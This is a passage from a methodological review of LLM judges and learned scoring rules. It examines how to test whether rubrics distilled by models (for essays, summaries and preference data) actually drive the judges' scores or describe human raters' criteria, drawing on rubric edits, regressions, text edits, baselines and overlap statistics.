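| Summaries, DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

(The figures are QWK for essays and rank correlation with human scores for summaries.)

For summaries, the difference between the last two columns is the benefit of ready-made guidelines, because both prompts name the same four criteria. That benefit ranges from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of DeepSeek-V2.5's improvement came from receiving the criteria and writing its own guidelines. For essays, the difference can also reflect a change in criteria, because the search could drop some and add new ones. All three judges scored essays worse with guidelines they wrote themselves than with no guidance, so the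 learned rule has a larger advantage over self-written guidelines. With Qwen2.5-7B, that advantage is 0.19, compared with 0.03 over no guidance.

Even an improvement over no guidance may not come from the rule's criteria for good writing. The judge scored essays too low without the rule, so almost any text that raised the scores might have improved agreement. To exclude this possibility, Meng and Mao would have needed a control prompt with irrelevant guidelines in the same format.

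### Editing the rule

A researcher can test a single sub-rule by editing it and having the judge grade the same essays again. Three edits would be informative for Organization:

- Delete the sub-rule. Essays with strong evidence but a confusing structure should now score higher. If the scores stay the same, the judge may have ignored the guideline, but it may also consider organization without being told to, or another sub-rule may cover the same quality.
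- Reverse it, so that a confusing progression earns a 5 or 6. A judge that follows the words should now give higher organization scores to confusing essays. If it continues to favor well-organized ones, it is relying on what it already associates with "organization".
- Replace it with something irrelevant, such as how often the essay mentions animals. If the judge's scores agree with people's as well as before, the guideline's content was not responsible for the agreement.

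Each version of a rule needs several runs because a judge may give the same essay different scores even when the rule is unchanged. Meng and Mao's search makes milder edits when it rewrites guidelines to be stricter or more lenient, but they do not report how much the scores changed.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested a subtler edit. They kept all the descriptions in a rubric but reversed the numbers, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back to the normal scale, which for a five-point scale means subtracting each score from 6. A judge that matches texts to descriptions should end up with the same score either way.

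Judges do not always repeat their own scores, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal version twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

where agreement is the share of texts that received exactly the same score. The correction matters. On SummEval, which Meng and Mao also used, reversing the scale left 81% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 82% of GPT-5.4's unchanged. Gemma seemed just as robust until the repeat runs showed that it normally reproduced 98% of its scores, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4. Its deficit was 0.17, and GPT-5.4's was 0.04.

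Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, for 35 combinations. The deficit was positive in 34 and exceeded 0.02, their threshold for a practical effect, in 30. The largest deficit was 0.33, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. The numbers attached to the descriptions clearly influenced the scores. It is hard to say how unusual this is because no people took the same test, and human raters might also make mistakes when 1 is the best score.

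A low deficit is only weak evidence that a judge follows the rule. A judge can pass the test by using words like "excellent" and "poor" to tell which end of the scale is good, without using the rest of the guideline. Reversing the descriptions themselves would be a harder test, because the judge would have to give high scores to something it normally marks down.

### Comparing the criterion scores with the overall score

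Many judges print a score for each criterion and an overall score, so researchers can check whether the two fit together without editing anything. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this fit "schematic adherence". They estimate it with a regression:

overall score = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + error

The regression finds the weights (b₁, b₂ and so on) that best predict the overall scores. A more flexible version adds squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two regressions' R² values, where 1 is a perfect fit.

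Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. The judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

| Judge | Schematic adherence (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
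| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

These are old models, and current ones may do better. The larger problem is interpreting R², which can be low for a faithful judge and high for an unfaithful one.

A judge can follow its weights exactly and still have a low R² if the importance of the criteria depends on the text. Suppose a question asks for computer code, and one answer scores 5 for correctness and 1 for style, while another scores 1 for correctness and 5 for style. The judge might count only correctness and give the answers a 5 and a 1 overall. If another question asks for a poem and its two answers have the same pairs of criterion scores, the judge might count only style and give them a 1 and a 5. Across the four answers, each pair of criterion scores leads to a 5 once and a 1 once, so R² is 0, even in the flexible version.

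This example resembles what happened on Arena-Hard Auto, because Feuer and colleagues told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question. Exceptions also lower R². If a rule gives a 1 to any essay that ignores the assignment, some well-organized essays will get a 1 overall. Technical failures can lower R² too, since the program recorded a tie when it could not find a verdict in the judge's response.

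A high R² can result from the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. A teacher who likes an essay might give it a 5 for organization, evidence and word choice without considering each one separately. An LLM could similarly generate criterion scores that match the overall score it was already likely to give. The criterion scores would then predict the overall score almost perfectly, but only because the overall score had shaped them.

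There is some evidence of a halo effect in LLM judges. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, so an answer's rank on one criterion nearly determined its rank on another. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzes 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on the same five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style each correlated at 0.80 or higher with a single underlying factor, labeled "Quality". Safety and conciseness were nearly unrelated to it, so the judge did not treat all the criteria as interchangeable.

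Such correlations can also arise without a halo effect, because the models that write the most correct answers may also write the most complete and polished ones. A careful human rater would then give correlated scores too. Neither analysis compares the judges' correlations with those of people who rated the same answers. Researchers could make that comparison on the ASAP++ essays, since annotators scored their organization, word choice and other attributes separately, although a halo effect may have influenced those scores too.

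In Feuer and colleagues' data, the criterion scores barely predicted the verdicts for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A halo effect would not explain this result, because if a single overall impression had produced both the scores and the verdicts, the scores should have predicted the verdicts well.

Feuer and colleagues also had the judges score one criterion at a time instead of all of them in one response. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but the scores changed substantially. The other criteria in the prompt may therefore affect a criterion's score, as a halo effect would predict, though the change of format could also explain the difference. Meng and Mao's search scores sub-rules separately, while Chain-of-Rule scores them together, so the same Organization guideline may produce different organization scores in the two settings.

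In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) build on schematic adherence by treating the unexplained part of the overall score as a bias. They calculate a judge's sensitivity to this bias as √(1 − R²), which is 0.95 for an R² of 0.10 and 0.51 for an R² of 0.74, and add random noise to the scores according to that sensitivity. The method is hard to justify for a judge that was told to vary its weights. It also favors judges with a halo effect, because a judge that copied its overall score into every criterion would have an R² of 1 and no measured bias.

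### Editing the text

A faithful score should change when the quality named in the rule changes, but not when irrelevant details do. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements by editing scientific claims and having judges assess whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, such as by extending it from one river basin to all basins. Others made it stronger, such as by deleting "may". The rest changed only the format, word order or formality.

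LLMs wrote the edits, and three human annotators judged which ones changed the correct verdict. The annotators compared the 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. Chen and colleagues kept 246 edits that most annotators said made a claim go further beyond its evidence, and 96 that most said did not. They dropped all the edits that added harmless-looking filler, partly because phrases like "as is well known" turned out to add a new claim.

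They then calculated two numbers for each judge:

stability = share of irrelevant edits that left the verdict unchanged

responsiveness = share of relevant edits that changed the verdict

Stability and responsiveness have to be considered together, because a judge can be perfectly stable by giving every text the same verdict, or perfectly responsive by changing its verdict after every edit. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked them for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff for counting a verdict as changed so that its stability was at least 0.90.

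Across seven judges, stability averaged 0.945 and responsiveness 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most responsive, changed its verdict after 56% of the relevant edits, compared with 9% for Llama 4 Scout.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger quantifier | Yes | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 0.445 |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 0.379 |
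| Turn one observation into a general property | Yes | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Yes | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 0.210 |
| Reorder the sentence | No | 0.084 |
| Change the formality | No | 0.053 |
| Change the format | No | 0.029 |

The judges did respond more to relevant edits than to irrelevant ones, but they missed most of the changes that people had noticed. The true responsiveness may be somewhat higher, because a judge could lower its score without crossing the cutoff. Most of the seven were also small or inexpensive models. (The abstract reports a further result, about what happens when a model is under pressure to be accurate, but the paper's results section lists that measurement as not yet made.)

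The same design would work well for a distilled rule. A researcher could shuffle the paragraphs of an essay and keep every sentence intact. The organization score should fall, and the word choice score should stay about the same. If both fall by the same amount, the judge probably has a halo effect, which a regression cannot reveal. The researcher should also repeat the test without the rule in the prompt, because a judge that already penalizes shuffled paragraphs might lower the organization score just as much without the Organization guideline.

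### Why exam rubrics work differently

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence that different models can apply a rule in the same way. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers three times, using rubrics extracted from the published exam materials where these existed.

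Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. Raising a judge's reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.6% of full marks. Six configurations of more powerful models gave nearly the same scores. The scores were not arbitrary, since the judges always gave blank answers zero and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

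These results seem to contradict the large differences between models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found, but Lin also ran a deletion test that helps explain the discrepancy. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and score levels from the rubric and kept the official answer wherever the exam board published one. Reliability (the share of score variance that reflects differences between answers) was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria and levels. When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

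So the judges agreed mainly because they could compare an answer with the official one. A distilled rule for essays has no official answer, only criteria and levels, and Lin deleted that part of the rubric with no measurable effect.

Lin's experiment leaves open whether criteria are useful for judging essays. The marks for the six models' essays differed by at most 4% of full marks, however much guidance the judges had. No people graded the essays, so we can't tell whether they were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

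Lin's finding should hold when the rules direct the judge to something definite, such as an official answer, a list of required facts or a source document, or when the judge can work out the right answer itself. Without the official answers, the judge still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question, but it lost about two thirds of that separation on the questions that depended on the official answer.

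Of the guidelines that Meng and Mao print, the one for the consistency of summaries fits this description best, because the judge can check each claim against the source. Kim and colleagues found that, for six of their seven judges, reversing the scale hurt results on consistency least among the SummEval criteria. For the seventh, GPT-5.4, it hurt consistency most. Results on coherence and relevance, which require judging the whole summary, usually worsened more.

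The choice of model probably matters more for scores on organization and word choice. Even on Lin's exam questions, judges from different model families disagreed by 0.039 of full marks on average, and judges from the same family by 0.021. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after a correction for differences in how they used the scale. Such differences are too small to affect many grades when there is an official answer to compare against. But if the rule is only "smooth transitions", a teacher who changes the model should assume that the scoring standard has changed too, and regrade some of the old essays to measure the change.

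## What agreement in scores shows about the rules

A judge can follow its rule closely and still disagree with people, so agreement with human scores needs a separate test. Meng and Mao tested their judges on 1,200 essays outside the training set. DeepSeek-V2.5 with a learned rule reached a QWK of 0.298, and RuAE, their trained evaluator, reached 0.379.

These figures are low for this collection. Meng and Mao do not report how well the two human raters agreed with each other, which would show roughly how much agreement to expect. But 0.379 can't be close to the limit set by inconsistent human scoring, because Doewes and colleagues' ridge regression, a simple statistical model, reached 0.66 or 0.74 on one of the same two prompts. Both the regression and RuAE had the advantage of learning from scored essays.

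Meng and Mao also report Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores. It is the share of essay pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

| Method | QWK | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5, no criteria | 0.086 | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, own guidelines | 0.055 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, learned rule | 0.298 | 0.323 |
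| DeepSeek-R1, no learned rule | 0.315 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no criteria | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, learned rule | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| RuAE (trained from Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.379 | 0.326 |
| Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on the scores | 0.017 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 0.017 | −0.027 |
| RoBERTa | 0.002 | −0.001 |

A judge that is one point too harsh on every essay loses QWK but keeps its tau. The rise in DeepSeek-V2.5's tau from 0.124 to 0.323 is therefore better evidence for the learned rule than the rise in its QWK, because a general upward shift in the scores could not have produced it. (Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, if the judge gave many essays the same score without the rule.)

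The rule helped the smaller Qwen model much less, and reinforcement learning then barely raised its tau. RuAE seems to lead in QWK because it puts scores at the right level, not because it is better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.326 would mean that it ordered about 66% of essay pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

The last three baselines in the table look broken. Two of them are BERT and RoBERTa, older and smaller language models that researchers usually train on examples of a task. Almost 2,400 training essays were available, and a ridge regression can predict scores on one of the same prompts, so it is hard to believe that both models learned nothing from the essays. The third is a Qwen model whose score fell from 0.286 to 0.017 after fine-tuning.

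The Amazon results also suggest a technical fault. The fine-tuned Qwen model's mean squared error was 5.54. Guessing three stars for every review cannot give an error above 4, because no rating is more than two stars from three. On the same reviews, RoBERTa nearly matched the best result with an error of 0.235, while the very similar BERT had 2.41. Perhaps the training failed, or the program misread some of the outputs. Beating these baselines on essays is therefore not evidence that a learned rule is good.

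### From matching scores to describing people

Suppose a better rule did reach a QWK of 0.80 on new essays. It would be tempting to conclude that the rule describes how people score. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Scores produced with the rule match people's scores on new texts.
2. They match because of the rule's criteria.
3. No rule with different criteria would match about as well.
4. A rule that matches the scores and has no rivals describes how people arrive at them.

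Testing a rule on held-out essays can show that its scores match a rater's, and editing the rule can show whether its criteria are responsible for the match. But other rules usually fit the scores about as well, and even if none did, the rule might not describe how the rater reasons.

Psychologists ran into this problem long before LLMs, when modeling experts' decisions with equations. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, discussed models that reproduce a clinician's judgments from information about the patient. He called them paramorphic, a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. An equation can likewise give the same answers as a clinician without working the way the clinician thinks.

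Two people can reason differently and still give every essay the same score. For example, one teacher might average an essay's scores for organization and evidence, while another forms a first impression from the evidence alone, then moves halfway toward the organization score. If an essay deserves a 5 for evidence and a 3 for organization, both teachers give it a 4, and they agree on every other essay too. No one could tell from the scores, however many there were, which teacher gave them. Someone would have to watch the teachers work or ask them, and people do not always know how they weigh things.

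A rule's weights can also be wrong without harming its predictions much. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed models that gave every variable the same weight. They predicted outcomes such as students' grades about as well as models with fitted weights, as long as each variable counted in the right direction.

Meng and Mao's search also uses equal weights. Suppose a rater weights evidence at 80% and organization at 20%, and scores on the two criteria have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across essays. An equal-weight average would still correlate at 0.98 with the rater's scores. A developer who saw that correlation might think the rater weighted the two criteria equally.

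Whole criteria can be interchangeable as well. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) gives the example of picking the best five out of 30 predictors for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The ten criteria in Meng and Mao's essay pool can form 252 sets of five. Meng and Mao do not report the rewards of individual rules, so it is unclear how many came close to the winners.

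### Criteria that rise and fall together

Rival rules are hardest to tell apart when good essays tend to be good in every way. Suppose raters average organization and evidence, and a search finds a rule that uses organization alone. If the two criteria vary equally and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the search's rule and the raters' average is

√((1 + r) / 2)

When r is 0.8, this is √0.9, or about 0.95. If organization and evidence were uncorrelated, it would be about 0.71, and the rule's omission would be much easier to notice.

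Errors in the scores make the two rules even harder to tell apart. Suppose the correct rule, the average, has a correlation of only 0.40 with the scores on real essays. The organization rule would then have a correlation of 0.38. In random samples of 200 essays, the number Meng and Mao used in their search, the wrong rule would have the higher correlation roughly one time in six.

A larger sample would eventually distinguish the two rules, but most of its essays would be of little use. If the scores on each criterion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, organization and evidence differ by two points or more in only about one in 600 essays. A sample of 200 would probably contain none.

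Writing such essays on purpose is more efficient. An essay with a clear structure and almost no evidence might deserve a 6 for organization and a 2 for evidence. The organization rule gives it a 6, and the average gives it a 4. If raters give essays like this about a 4, the organization rule is wrong, even if it predicted scores well on ordinary essays. The researcher could also shuffle the paragraphs of good essays, as in the test of whether a judge follows its rule, and have people score the results. Raters may treat contrived essays differently from real ones, so some of the essays should be real student work with uneven strengths.

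### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem with people's choices between pairs of LLM answers. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an LLM uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts from existing judgments and searches for a constitution that would reproduce them.

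Their measure is simple. An LLM reads the constitution and chooses the better answer in each pair, and agreement is the percentage of pairs for which its choice matches the original one. The goal is the constitution with the highest agreement among all those with at most n principles. The search has five steps:

1. An LLM sees one pair, with the annotator's choice marked, and proposes principles of up to ten words that might explain it. Two prompts produce more variety, because one of them asks for rules that select for bad traits.
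2. A program groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It picks one principle at random from each cluster.
4. An LLM applies each remaining principle to the pairs and decides whether it favors the first answer, favors the second or is irrelevant.
5. The program removes principles that do not help, along with those that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

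With this ranking, a broad principle and a narrow one can score the same. Out of 100 pairs, a principle that is right on 50 and wrong on 40 has a net score of 10, and so does one that is right on 12, wrong on 2 and irrelevant to the rest.

Unlike in Meng and Mao's method, the LLM is given the human judgments when it writes, so the data can influence the wording. But the LLM is prompted to say why it thinks the annotator made the choice, and an LLM can always produce some answer.

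Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with known answers. Each dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three principles. One dataset used principles unrelated to quality: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. Another favored truthful, helpful and polite answers. The last reversed those choices, so the false, useless or rude answer was always preferred.

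| Artificial dataset | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with a learned constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices reversed | 0% | 84% |

(The judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the figures are averages over six runs.)

The learned constitutions clearly contained information about the arbitrary and reversed choices, but Findeis and colleagues measured agreement on the same 30 pairs that the search had used. They report that the principles often corresponded closely to the real ones, but they don't count how many of the three each constitution recovered. That count would have been a more direct test, because agreement can be high even when the principles are wrong. On the arbitrary choices, constitutions with three principles reached 75% agreement and those with five reached 87%, although only three principles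 had produced the data.

Agreement was also uninformative when the LLM already shared the annotators' preferences. On the truthful, helpful and polite data, adding a constitution lowered agreement from 100% to 92%. On 65 unseen pairs from AlpacaEval, a collection of comparisons between LLM answers, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with real human choices from 73% to 68%. A developer who reported only the 68% could easily credit the constitution for agreement that came from the model's existing preferences.

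Findeis and colleagues reversed the AlpacaEval choices to make the task harder. A learned constitution then raised GPT-4o's agreement on unseen pairs from 27% to 66%. They suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's usual preferences might make it adopt an "opposite persona" and choose the worse answer even in pairs the principles don't cover. If so, part of the agreement comes from something that isn't in the constitution. Consistent with this, repeating similar principles instead of removing duplicates raised agreement to 70%.

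They also learned constitutions for two individual users and two demographic groups. The first user had made only 12 choices, so the rise in agreement from 83% to 93% amounts to about one more choice matched. The second had made only nine, and the rise from 89% to 94% amounts to half a choice on average. There were no separate test pairs.

The constitution for one of the groups illustrates underdetermination. It came from 30 pairs in which people from the same region had preferred an answer by the model Mistral-7b to another model's answer. The principles suggested that this group liked concise answers. But because Mistral-7b wrote every preferred answer, any other habit that set it apart from the other models would also have fit the choices.

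Constitutions learned from the same collection can conflict. On the original AlpacaEval choices, three of the six runs produced principles favoring verbose or redundant answers, while one constitution contained a principle favoring concise ones. The runs used different random subsets of the data, which may explain some of the difference.

Findeis and colleagues write that several quite different constitutions may explain a dataset equally well, and that a principle that explains the data well may have played no part in the annotators' decisions. Their software displays a warning about this every time it generates a constitution. They also worry that someone could pick whichever explanation of a demographic group's preferences best supports a prejudice.

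They still see a use for principles that nobody consciously followed. In two large collections, the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to about 97% of pairs and matched people's choices in 57% to 58% of those. Hardly anyone would give that as a reason for choosing an answer, but a model trained on the choices could learn to write long answers, so it is useful to know about the pattern. The method can also miss harmful patterns, so a constitution that contains none does not show that the data are free of them.

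### Keeping the rules that recover the preference

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, which tests rules as soon as an LLM writes them. The LLM sees a pair of answers and which one people chose, then writes rules that should lead to the same choice. If a judge applying those rules picks the other answer, the LLM receives feedback and revises them, up to ten times.

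On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the share of rules that recovered the preference rose from 86% at the start to 96% by the end. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, it rose from 94% to 99%.

The criteria then go into a pool, from which a program selects a varied set. It represents each criterion as a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its meaning, and chooses criteria that increase the "coding rate":

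coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² m))

Here E holds the embeddings of the m selected criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. With embeddings of length 1 and natural logarithms, one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10. Selection stops when new criteria add too little to the coding rate. This happened after 70 pairs and left about 60 criteria, which an LLM grouped into five broad dimensions, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

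Variety is the only criterion in this selection, so people's preferences do not directly affect it. Each of the final dimensions also predicts those preferences only weakly on its own. When a dimension favored one of the two answers, people had chosen that answer in 59% to 68% of cases.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter to prepare training data for a model that writes rules. An LLM first analyzes each of two answers on the relevant dimensions and must quote passages that support its analysis. A larger "teacher" model compares the two analyses and writes a short set of criteria. A judge then uses those criteria to choose between the answers, and Liu and colleagues keep the set only if the judge's choice matches the recorded preference.

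The quotations tie the criteria to real differences between the answers, but the filter does not show which difference mattered to the annotator. Suppose an annotator chose an answer because it was correct, and it was also longer and contained a numbered list. Criteria about correctness, length or lists would all lead the judge to the same answer, so all of them would pass. Passing the filter shows only that a set of criteria is sufficient for a judge to make the choice, although Liu and colleagues call the differences they extract causal factors. Some of the preferences in their data are based on GPT-4's scores, so there is no human reason behind them.

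A choice between two answers is also a very easy test. A rule that picked at random would pass half the time, and in ten tries at least one such rule would pass with 99.9% probability. Real criteria are better than random ones, but the high success rates in Auto-Rubric partly reflect the number of tries allowed. Repeating the procedure with the preferences reversed would show how readily the LLM can justify a choice that nobody made.

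Xie and colleagues measured how much the checking contributes to accuracy. On the RM-Bench benchmark, rules that the LLM revised without checking reached 85.8%, and rules that it revised with checking reached 88.1%. On RewardBench2, the scores were 82.0% and 82.3%. The checking can make rules more useful for prediction, but these results provide no evidence about annotators' reasons.

Liu and colleagues also report an experiment meant to expose redundant criteria in an earlier dataset, where most examples had at least seven. When they deleted some criteria at random and retrained a model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were unnecessary. The result also means that accuracy was nearly useless for deciding which of those criteria to believe.

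### Stability across searches

Finding the same rule in repeated searches would seem to count against underdetermination. Meng and Mao offer two such pieces of evidence, one about the best rules from a search and one about the LLM's proposals.

The ten best rules from their standard search had more in common than the ten best from the search that used pairs of texts (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 against 0.127). Their entropy was also lower, at 2.960 against 3.791. Entropy is higher when the rules draw on many different sub-rules about equally often:

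entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is each sub-rule's share of all the sub-rules in the ten rules. If the logarithm is to base 2, which Meng and Mao do not specify, the standard rules are about as varied as if they drew equally on eight sub-rules, and the others as if they drew equally on 14.

The standard reward therefore leads to more uniform rules. But the ten best rules from one search are likely to be similar, since each move in the search tree changes a rule only slightly. For example, a rule with five sub-rules has a Jaccard similarity of 5/6, or 0.83, to the same rule with one sub-rule added. Separate searches with new samples of essays would better test whether the method consistently finds similar rules. If several rules with an average similarity below 0.5 all rank among the best, the scores are not enough to choose between them.

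The other evidence comes from 15 runs in which the LLM proposed lists of criteria. Most of the lists had a similarity of 0.3 to 0.4 with one another. For example, two lists of six criteria that share only three have a similarity of 3/9, or 0.33, because they contain nine different criteria in total.

Even a perfect match would not have been evidence about the raters, because the proposal prompt contains no human scores. The similarities can come only from the prompt and the model's tendencies. An LLM trained on thousands of writing guides will probably suggest organization and word choice no matter who scored the essays. To separate these tendencies from the influence of the data, a researcher could shuffle the human scores among the essays and rerun the whole search. Any criteria that still kept appearing in the best rules would do so for reasons other than the raters' judgments.

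Xie and colleagues' results show that accuracy can stay stable even when the rules change. They ran Auto-Rubric five times on different samples of human preferences and got a different set of rules each time. Across four benchmarks and two judge models, the standard deviation in accuracy was at most 0.38 points. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, and it is for someone who only needs a good judge. But someone who wants to know what the annotators valued can't use accuracy to choose among the five sets of rules.

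The source of the preferences hardly affected the scores either. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, rules from human preferences averaged 84.6% on the benchmarks and rules from GPT-4's scores averaged 84.4%. Both sets include accuracy, following the user's requirements, clarity and thorough coverage. Only the human-derived set has a dimension for keeping a story's tone and characters consistent, and only the GPT-4-derived set has one for ethical responsibility. The overlap may mean that people and GPT-4 value mostly the same things, or that the LLM that wrote both sets describes good answers the same way whatever preferences it is given.

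### Baselines that ignore the explanation

An agreement score is more informative when a researcher also knows how high a score is possible without the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an example of this in automated interpretability, where LLMs describe the features inside a language model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that might, for example, appear when the text mentions a month.

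One common test of a description, called fuzzing, shows an LLM the description and a short text with some words or word fragments marked. The LLM decides whether the marked parts fit the description. If its answers match the feature's activity, the description gets a high score.

Chen looked at stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each text in which a feature was active was 17 word fragments long, and in 91.3% of cases the activity peaked on the middle fragment. One could therefore answer without reading the description, by saying yes whenever the middle fragment was marked. This rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLMs that read the descriptions.

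The exact size of that gap is uncertain because Chen had to reconstruct the marks, which the stored tests did not record. When Chen instead assumed random positions for the marks in the inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly better than the LLMs across individual tests. A rule that only counted the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

This does not mean that the LLMs were using the shortcut. In the few cases where the middle fragment pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. But a score of 0.838 does not show that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

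Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The scorer must beat the best rule that ignores the explanation, and its score must fall to that rule's level or lower when it receives the explanation of something else. Good explanations can meet both conditions. On ordinary text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev predicted the activity of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.331. With shuffled explanations, the correlation fell to 0.013, slightly below the 0.015 achieved by the best rule based only on position.

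The same conditions would suit distilled scoring rules. For essays, one baseline could predict scores from length alone, and another could take the scores the judge gives without a rule and adjust them to match the human distribution. A third could give the judge a rule learned from a different task. Meng and Mao's comparison with a judge that has no criteria is a start, but it includes none of these baselines.

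As a baseline for the reversed AlpacaEval choices, Findeis and colleagues took GPT-4o's choices without a constitution and swapped every one. The swapped choices agreed with the reversed data 72% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o with a learned constitution. GPT-4o may therefore have gotten nothing more from the constitution than a signal to pick the worse answer.

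## Whether the rules name the criteria that people use

Rules with different criteria can predict the same scores, so some researchers compare the rules' criteria with a list that people wrote. This criterion overlap is easy to calculate, but its meaning depends heavily on where the two lists came from.

### The test on essays

Meng and Mao compared the criteria in the rules with a human list for the ASAP essays. Their search selected from ten criteria, six of which were on the human list.

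| Criterion in the pool | On the human list | In the best learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and Content | Yes | Yes |
| Organization | Yes | Yes |
| Word Choice | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence Fluency | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence and Support | Yes | Yes |
| Conventions | Yes | No |
| Originality and Creativity | No | No |
| Audience Awareness | No | No |
| Clarity and Coherence | No | No |
| Engagement and Impact | No | No |

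All five learned criteria are on the human list, so precision is 1.00. Recall is 5/6, or 0.83, because only Conventions is missing. Jaccard similarity is also 0.83, because the two lists share five of their six distinct criteria.

Some overlap was inevitable, because most of the pool was on the human list. Someone who picked five criteria at random would get 5 × 6/10 = 3 matches on average. To find out how often luck alone would produce five, Meng and Mao used a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability of drawing a certain number of marked items from a limited pool. There are 252 ways to choose five criteria out of ten. Six of them contain only human criteria, one for each human criterion that could be left out:

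p = C(6,5) × C(4,0) / C(10,5) = 6/252 = 0.024

C(10,5) is the number of ways to choose five items from ten. The p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Meng and Mao write that the result demonstrates "substantial algorithmic learning of human-relevant evaluation criteria".

The same formula gives the probability of every other result they could have obtained.

| Matches out of five | Precision | Recall | Ways to choose | Probability of at least this many |
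|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 120 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 60 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 6 | 0.024 |

Only a perfect score could have been statistically significant. If the search had picked Audience Awareness instead of Sentence Fluency, precision would have been 0.80, and random picks do at least that well 26% of the time (66/252).

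Sentence Fluency is also the weakest of the five matches. The list of learned criteria combines several high-reward rules, and the essay guidelines that Meng and Mao print cover only the other four. If those four make up a single rule, all of its criteria are on the human list, but four criteria picked at random would all be on it 7% of the time (15/210). The result is therefore statistically significant for the combined list but not for the rule that a judge might receive.

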